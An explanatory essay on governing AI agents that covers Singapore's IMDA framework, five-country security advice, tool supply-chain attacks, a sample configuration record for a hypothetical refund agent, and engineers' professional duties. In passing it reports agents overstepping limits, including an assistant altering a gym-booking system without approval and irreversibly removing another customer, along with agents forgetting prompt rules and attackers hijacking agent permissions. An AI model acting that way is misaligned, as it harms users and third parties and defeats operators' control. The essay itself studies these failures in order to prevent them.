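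Technical teams should enforce limits in software where they can, instead of relying on prompts. In a related case study on OpenClaw, IMDA warns that rules in a prompt may be "forgotten", as Summer Yue believed hers had been. Before launch, teams should test whether the agent uses the right tools and asks for approval when it should. They should then release it gradually, monitor it and review significant changes. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), says IMDA is preparing guidelines for testing agents.

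In another of IMDA's examples, an agent runs the monthly payroll at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, under strict limits. Before each run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond that. The lamp shop could set a similar limit without special hardware if its payment company offers a key that expires each month and can refund no more than £500 in total.

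The framework's advice for users depends on their role. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which describes the first version, people who only interact with an agent should know its limits and have a human to contact. Employees who use agents in their own work mainly need training, and IMDA also wants them to keep up their basic skills. A clerk who hasn't handled a refund for two years will struggle to judge the agent's work or take over when it fails.

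### A more cautious line from five countries

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand issued stricter advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It also suggests that organisations consider whether they could simplify the task or stop doing it. A payroll agent like the one IMDA presents as a good example would be very unlikely to qualify, and even the refund agent might not.

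The agencies write from a security perspective, and two of their invented scenarios illustrate their concerns. In one, a company connects an outside scheduling component to its customer service agent and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the old permissions and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would help with this problem. In the other, an attacker approves payments through a purchasing agent's account. The log shows what looks like the agent's normal work, so even a complete log may not show who was behind an action.

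The agencies also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Alice's rule in the Singapore hypothetical let the agent judge which actions were "high-impact", and another agent might not have recognised the break-in as high-impact.

Something like that hypothetical happened within months. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian centre repeated its advice in August after an AI assistant changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The user hadn't approved this, and the other customer couldn't have prevented it. The booking system apparently accepted the change, so the gym's software needed attention too.

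Liu lists the general AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, among the official documents that bear on agents. Liu finds that most of these documents don't explicitly mention scaffolding, because their drafters had models or whole systems in mind. The five countries' agencies also refer readers to NIST's advice on "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request, even those from inside it. The AI AGENT Act, if Congress passed it, would give NIST work specifically on agents.

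### Third-party tools as a supply chain

Most companies get some of their agent's tools from others, including skills, plug-ins and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Liu argues that organisations should treat these like any other outside software they depend on. Even a text-only skill works much like a program, because the model reads it and acts on it.

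Liu's main example is an attack from March 2026 on axios, a component that developers download about 100 million times a week. The attacker took over a leading maintainer's account and released two versions. These left axios's own code unchanged but installed a second component, which put remote-control malware on the machine. Someone who reviewed only axios's code would have found nothing wrong. Coding agents routinely install such components, and Liu points out that they won't stop to read the list of changes. Many human developers don't either, but automated systems can install a component in hundreds of projects in a day.

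The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions. They warn that attackers publish tools under names similar to real ones, and that models more often choose tools whose descriptions are written to persuade. But a shop that stays on an approved version misses security fixes until somebody approves the next one. The software firm is better placed than the shop to keep the list current, since it can check each new version once for all of its customers.

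### A sample record for the refund agent

A configuration record can be short. This one describes the version of the lamp shop's agent that pays refunds itself.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and software | Model and version; refund agent 3.2; both update automatically |
| Tools | Look up an order, refund an order, send an e-mail, save a note |
| Keys | One payment key; can refund any order in full; never expires |
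| Memory rules | Separate notes for each customer; no source recorded; no expiry |
| Approval gates | None in the software; the prompt says "Ask me before refunding more than £50" |
| Limits | 20 steps per e-mail; no daily cap on refunds |
| Owner | The shop's owner; the software firm for the code |
| Review | Last on 1 September; next on 1 December or when a tool, key or model changes |

A careful reader should notice several problems before the agent makes a mistake. The £50 rule appears only in the prompt, while the key allows refunds of any size. The software saves customers' claims without recording who made them. Nothing limits the total, so a fault that repeats refunds could continue all weekend. The review entry also conflicts with the first line, because nobody can review a new model in time if it installs automatically.

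The entry for keys is the easiest to get wrong. PocketOS would probably have left its Railway token out of such a record, because it had never given the agent that token. The record should therefore include every key the agent can reach, and someone has to search the machine for them.

These entries would not show other errors, such as the model reading one cracked shade as two broken lamps, or the firm's code sending some refunds twice. An entry may also be false. Before July, Anthropic would have wrongly written "no internet access" for its contractor's test environment. The best protection is to test the entries by attempting actions that the agent should not be able to take, as IMDA advises in its OpenClaw case study. The shop could ask the agent for a £60 refund on a test order and see whether anything stops the payment.

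The record also covers only one organisation's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no common authority. When agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. Suppose many customers' shopping assistants find that the refund agent pays at once when an e-mail mentions a cut finger, and they begin to mention cut fingers. The shop loses money, even though every entry in its record may be correct and every refund within its limits.

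### What buyers can find out

The shop can't complete the record without information from the software firm and its suppliers. Ten of the fourteen systems in Liu's comparison are open source, so a buyer with enough expertise can read their code to see how they work. Liu lists the other four (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Manus) as closed, although other researchers have studied Codex's source code.

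According to Liu, the products differ most in ways that aren't visible from outside. A buyer who compares only prices and test scores would miss these differences, which include how many permission checks each tool call must pass, whether anyone can read the compaction summaries, whether the trajectory survives an upgrade, and how well the software isolates sub-agents.

IMDA tells buyers to ask vendors for limited-scope keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a vendor can't provide them, the buyer should look for another product or give the agent a narrower task. The drug company MSD narrows the task by default, restricting agents in the software it buys to the vendor's own platform. A small shop has little power to demand disclosure, but it can still refuse to connect its bank account to a product it doesn't understand.

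### Formality, speed and cost

Documentation can easily become a formality. The software firm could copy the same record for 500 customers, and each owner could sign it unread. Liu cites a benchmark in which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety, which demonstrates the problem, but neither Liu nor the public agencies offer evidence that organisations with such records have fewer incidents. The main reply is that many entries are specific enough to test, unlike a general promise to use AI responsibly. Even an unread record is of some use after a loss because it shows what the firm told the shop.

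Settings may also change too fast for anyone to approve every change. The software firm may edit its prompt every week, and the model developer may release an update in between. IMDA proposes deciding in advance which changes require a review. A new tool, a key with broader access or a different model would need one, but a new apology in the e-mails wouldn't.

This works only if people can recognise the important changes, but one of the experiments showed that even listing an available action can change what a model does. The firm should therefore run automatic tests after every change and save human review for the types of change on its list. Hard limits reduce the burden further. If the payment key doesn't allow refunds above £50, no edit to the prompt can make the agent issue a larger one.

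Cost is the most serious objection for small organisations. Liu claims, without giving figures, that building competent scaffolding costs about as much as running the model, and worries that institutions without engineers will depend on products they can't inspect. The proposed remedies are public templates, shared tests and open-source scaffolding that smaller institutions can adapt.

The lamp shop's software firm can fill in most of the record once for all its customers. The owner has to add only the key, the limits and the responsible person, which she could do in an hour. She can't afford independent testing or round-the-clock supervision, but that is a reason to give the agent less access, not to skip the record.

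### What is binding

None of these documents is binding unless a law or contract adopts its recommendations. Liu makes recommendations, IMDA calls its framework a "living document" of emerging practice, and the five agencies say their guide is general material, not legal advice. The EU's AI Act will require documentation for high-risk systems, but the refund agent normally isn't one.

Large buyers, such as a ministry or a bank, can require a configuration record, readable logs and a list of third-party tools in their next purchase contract without waiting for legislation. The lamp shop would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it might benefit if the supplier had already prepared a configuration record for a bigger customer.

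Voluntary advice can also matter in a negligence case, because a court deciding what care was reasonable may consider public agencies' recommendations. Since May 2026, a software firm that ships a refund agent with an unlimited payment key goes against the published advice of five governments' security agencies. The firm could hardly claim that the idea of a narrower key was unknown, though it would still have a defence if the shop had insisted on the unlimited one.

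## Professional duties proposed for people who build agents

Liu, IMDA and the five cyber security agencies address their advice to organisations. But an employee creates the key or leaves out the approval gate, and she may be the first to know that the design is unsafe. If her carelessness causes harm, her employer usually pays the damages, so liability rules give her little guidance on what she should do. Codes of ethics have offered such guidance for decades, and agents have prompted some newer proposals.

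### An unrestricted key by Friday

Suppose the software firm that makes the lamp shop's agent has promised its customers a version that issues refunds itself, starting on Friday. An engineer needs two more weeks to finish a check that compares each refund with the order and blocks any refund above the shop's limit. Her manager asks her to launch on Friday without the check, using a payment key that can refund any order in full, and to add the check later.

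The *Code of Ethics* for software engineers, written jointly by the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery and dated 1999, allows engineers to approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and it passes appropriate tests. Under the code, they should also report potential dangers to the appropriate people, warn their employer promptly if a project is likely to go wrong, and make sure that the employer and the client understand and accept any significant tradeoffs.

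The other code, from ACM (2018), covers everyone who works in computing. Under it, they should resist inducements to neglect quality and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its builders should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. The code also makes a professional's own ethical judgment the final guide in deciding whether to accept an assignment.

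Neither code forbids the launch outright, but the engineer would struggle to call her belief in its safety well-founded. Suppose 200 test e-mails produced no wrong refund. The true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or 15 wrong refunds in every 1,000 cases, and with no cap, each could be for the full price of the order.

She should first tell the manager in writing what the key can do, what the tests have and haven't shown, and how long the check will take. She could also offer something for Friday, such as the version that only drafts replies, or a key with a low monthly ceiling if the payment company sells one. If the manager still wants the unrestricted key, the shops need to know and decide for themselves. Their consent counts for a lot because a wrong refund mostly costs the shop its own money. It would count for less if the agent could publish customers' addresses, since a shop can't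 accept that risk on its customers' behalf.

If the manager wants to launch without telling the shops, she should refuse to approve the release and go to his superior. ACM accepts that an employee may have to blow the whistle when leaders don't act, but warns that misguided reports can also do harm. An internal complaint will often be enough for a fault that puts some shops' money at risk. Silence would be much harder to defend if the firm were telling shops about a limit that didn't exist.

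The manager also has duties under the IEEE Computer Society code. He must not ask an engineer to violate it, and he must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. He must also estimate schedules realistically and state how uncertain the estimates are. The Friday promise may therefore have been the first breach, since it came before anyone mentioned a key.

The codes are hard to enforce. ACM can discipline its members, but an engineer who never joined has no membership to lose, and a manager can reassign the work to a colleague with fewer concerns. The codes do make it easier for an engineer to object, because she can cite a standard that existed before the disagreement, but they won't protect her job if the firm ignores them.

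Stack Overflow's *From capabilities to responsibilities*, an article first published by O'Reilly, describes a design in which the agent cannot act directly. It submits a proposal, and separate software checks the proposal against written limits before anything happens. In the article's insurance example, an agent with authority up to £10 million proposes to cover a property worth £15 million, so the software sends the case to a senior underwriter. The underwriter no longer has to review every £2 million case. An agent that issues refunds could work the same way.

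The limits also have a recorded author, so an investigator can find out who set them. But in the article's sample file the author is "compliance@example.com", which could be a shared mailbox. The design slows every payment slightly, and someone has to write and maintain the limits. Stack Overflow warns that badly chosen thresholds either send reviewers too many cases or hide the ones they should see. A firm that starts building this only days before a launch will still miss its deadline.

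### A name on every agent

In ITPro, Daria Hvizdalova proposes a rule for agents at work: "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The named person must have authority to change or suspend the agent's work, and the company should test how quickly it can withdraw the agent's permissions. Donna Wilczek adds that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design. Both work for software companies, and they offer experience and opinion but no evidence that named owners reduce accidents.

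OpenAI's experience before the attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the idea of naming one responsible person. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know what on-call staff had learned in June. Someone with the power to stop the tests and a duty to collect such warnings might have connected the two events, but naming that person would have changed nothing if the warnings had still gone to somebody else.

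An employer can also use a named owner as a scapegoat. Suppose the firm names the engineer as owner of the refund agent, the manager overrules her about the key, and the agent pays out thousands of pounds by mistake. The firm can then blame her as the owner, which puts her in the moral crumple zone. To tell whether she was really the owner, an investigator could ask whether she could have stopped the launch without permission, and who overruled her. Here the answers point to the manager, but the investigator can establish them only if the firm kept a record of her objection and his reply.

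Even an owner with real power doesn't control everything the agent does. The model developer trained the model, the shop wrote the returns policy and customers write the e-mails, so it would be unfair to blame one person for every bad result. But engineers can answer for narrower things. Under the IEEE Computer Society code, they should accept full responsibility for "their own work". Choosing the agent's key is part of that work, even if the model's next misreading is not. An engineer can be expected to know how much money the agent could pay out if it misreads an e-mail, though she can't promise that it will read every one correctly.

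### Explaining what was released

In *Own the Outer Loop*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that somebody must be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what will happen if that judgment is wrong, which he calls "answerability". He suggests that every codebase have an "accountability contract" that records, for each accepted change, the checks behind it, the evidence and the person accountable.

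His questions apply well to the Friday launch. The engineer could easily explain what changed, but she would have trouble explaining why it was safe, because telling the model in the prompt to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. If she was wrong, the agent could refund any order in full until somebody noticed. A manager who has to write that answer down and sign it may decide that the check is worth two weeks.

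The duty is becoming harder to meet as agents write more of the software. Osmani cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which 42% of committed code was AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted. He also cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who used AI scored 50% on a test of how well they understood their code, compared with 67% for those who didn't. An engineer may therefore be accountable for a release she understands less well than she would have a few years ago.

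Osmani wants people to set the limits, examine samples of the work and decide whether the evidence justifies a release, but doesn't ask them to read every line. This is realistic, but it makes the engineer's explanation of the release depend on the tests. If the tests never included a dropped connection, the engineer can explain the release fluently and still not know that the agent may pay the same refund twice.

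The explanation can also go out of date. The refund agent's model updates automatically, so an explanation that was true on Friday may be false by the following month, even if no one at the software firm has changed anything. ACM demands frequent reassessment, which would address this problem, but an engineer can't keep reassessing an agent after she has moved to another project or employer, so the duty has to pass to a successor. She can help her successor by stating which model version her approval covers and which tests to repeat after an update. She can also put the most important limit on the key, where a model update can't affect it.

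### How designers see their own responsibility

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) provides some evidence on how practitioners think about these questions. The three, with a fourth researcher, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies for about an hour each. Participants included product designers, user experience researchers and software engineers, with experience ranging from two to more than 15 years. The researchers later interviewed 15 of them again to refine the findings.

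The interviewees were comfortable with a language model when they could treat it as a tool that made suggestions, while a person made the decision and was responsible for the result. "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision", one software engineer told the researchers. They hesitated when the model worked more like a teammate whose contribution to a decision was hard to separate from their own. Some still valued working with it this way for brainstorming, as long as a person clearly made the final judgment.

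When ownership was unclear, teams narrowed the model's task, added reviews or rearranged the work. If that failed, they often dropped the idea, even when they expected the model to perform well. An applied AI engineer attributed one success to making the role clearer rather than making the model better.

This suggests that at least some designers treat responsibility as part of the design, not as something to leave to lawyers after an accident. It doesn't show how common that is, because the researchers looked for patterns of reasoning and did not count opinions. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. All the interviewees worked for large companies with established AI products, so the study doesn't cover freelancers, start-ups or volunteers. It also dealt with language models in general, not agents specifically.

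Vishwarupe and colleagues report that teams restructured work so that people remained "visibly in control". This remedy deserves some suspicion, because a design that satisfies the company's idea of accountability may still leave the reviewer unable to catch errors. An approval button makes a person visible, but the Claude Code testers had that visible role and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

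### Answering for a promise

A different approach would make each contributor answer only for what it promised. The model developer, for example, would answer for the model's advertised abilities, and the payment company for checking keys as described. Mark Burgess helped develop promise theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts act independently. Its basic rule is that nobody can promise anything on behalf of anyone else. The software firm can therefore promise that its code will block refunds above £50, but not that the model will never generate a request for one.

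Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places most of the responsibility on those who accept a promise, not on those who make it. Under what he calls the Downstream Principle, recipients are responsible for relying on what they receive because they can refuse it, check it or find a second supplier.

In the lamp shop example, the model produces a request to refund £80. The scaffolding is downstream of the model, so whoever built the scaffolding is responsible for acting on the request. The payment company's system is downstream of the scaffolding, so the company is responsible for allowing the payment. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user has final responsibility for using the whole chain. Providers remain responsible for serious bugs.

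This standard is demanding and mostly sensible for designers of scaffolding. A designer can't excuse an £80 refund by saying that the model requested it, because her software could have blocked it. The principle also supports the criticism of Railway, whose API accepted a deletion that it could have delayed.

Transferring responsibility by agreement works less well further down the chain. Burgess treats the user's acceptance of the terms and conditions as a transfer of responsibility for safe use, while admitting that people often agree with "only half a thought". The shop could refuse the agent, but it couldn't inspect the code or the compaction instructions. Being able to refuse a whole product is a much weaker power than being able to check one part of it. The new EU directive does not allow such a transfer for the harm it covers.

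Burgess also warns against looking for a human scapegoat. He thinks that when an agent has several components and a design that changes from one request to the next, it may be impossible to trace a decision to any particular person. He imagines societies treating an agent first as an object, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. His point about tracing decisions may be right about why a model produced a certain word. It is much less convincing about the Friday launch, where a named manager asked for an unrestricted key and a named engineer decided whether to supply it.

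Even so, promises could make a designer's duties more precise. In Burgess's theory, a promise can be unwritten, as when a door handle's shape and position promise that it will open the door. Likewise, a chat window that accepts orders in plain English arguably promises to understand "STOP OPENCLAW". If the software firm listed its promises, including those its design implies, the engineer could test each one before release and would know which failures she was responsible for.

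### Licences and malpractice

Professional codes and named owners both depend on the employer's goodwill, but a licensing requirement would not. If the law allowed only a licensed engineer to approve an agent that moves customers' money, a manager couldn't get around one engineer's refusal simply by asking a more willing colleague, because anyone who approved the agent would risk losing the right to practise. This is a better argument for licensing than the hope that an exam would make engineers more skilful.

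An exam would also be hard to write. In February 2026, few engineers could have said from test results how often compaction drops a user's instruction, because the detailed studies came later. A syllabus could cover older principles, such as access keys with narrow permissions, independent backups and tests before release. Following these principles would have prevented several of the year's worst losses, but software engineers could learn them without a special licence for AI.

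Malpractice is negligence by a member of a profession, and courts judge it by what a competent colleague would have done. Extending it to people who build agents would let an injured customer sue the engineer personally. Herbosch's comparison with medical malpractice concerns only causation and doesn't extend to personal liability. Expert witnesses could probably agree that giving an agent an unrestricted payment key was careless. They would find it harder to agree on how a summary should preserve a user's rules, because the field has no settled practice.

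Personal liability would also do little to compensate victims. An engineer on a salary can't repay the losses of 500 shops, so her employer would have to pay to insure her. If courts singled out the person who typed the setting, the manager who demanded it might escape liability, so a malpractice rule would have to cover the people who give the orders as well as those who carry them out.

### California's register of AI auditors

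California has begun to regulate a related occupation, AI auditing. A law enacted in September 2026, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of people and firms that assess AI systems on behalf of others. From 1 January 2029, they must register before they offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A general check of the lamp shop's agent might therefore fall outside the law.

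To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the state a description of its services, any certifications it holds and its auditing procedures. The state requires no exam or degree. The auditor's team must together have the necessary skills, and auditors must state in their report what they could not examine. They must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not audit a system they materially designed or operated for the client, so the engineer behind the refund agent couldn't certify her own work.

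Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. After giving the auditor a chance to respond or correct the problem, the state can remove it from the register, which bars it from doing this work. California already has a licensing board for accountants, and the law leaves much of their supervision to that board.

This resembles a regulated occupation in some ways, with entry rules, standards of conduct and a way to exclude offenders. The state can adopt further standards of competence. But registration is much weaker than a licence, and the register must carry a statement that California does not endorse anyone on it. The final text is looser than an earlier draft, which would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Auditors now may not seek a job with the client during the audit, but they can apply for one as soon as it ends.

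According to Citizen Portal, an opponent from the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. A supporter compared AI audits with audited financial statements. That comparison also supports the opponent's point, since financial auditors can check a company's books against established accounting rules. The enacted law asks AI auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist, so its value in 2029 will depend on which standards exist by then. A separate law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

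The register and its whistleblower protection don't cover the engineer at the software firm. The law protects an auditor's employees who report that the auditor has broken its rules. But if a future law required an outside audit of agents that handle money, the engineer would have an ally in the auditor, whose livelihood wouldn't depend on her manager.

### Newcomers and volunteers

California limits the fees for its register to the cost of running it, but even the paperwork of registering is easier for a large firm than for one person. Requiring a full licence to build agents would exclude far more people. Few of OpenClaw's volunteers would take an exam just to fix a small fault. The project would lose useful repairs, including some to its safety features, and established companies would face fewer competitors.

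The two codes avoid this by applying to beginners without barring anyone from the work. The IEEE Computer Society code covers trainees and students, and ACM asks people who lack the skills for an assignment to tell their employer or client, who may give them time to learn. A newcomer can therefore work on the refund agent as long as she admits what she doesn't know about payments.

A narrower licence could apply only to the person who approves a commercial release of an agent with access to other people's money or records. Anybody could still write the code. That rule would not have covered Summer Yue's case, because nobody sold her the software. If the licence extended to free software, somebody would have to sign for each release, and volunteers might reasonably stop publishing rather than risk their careers by signing.
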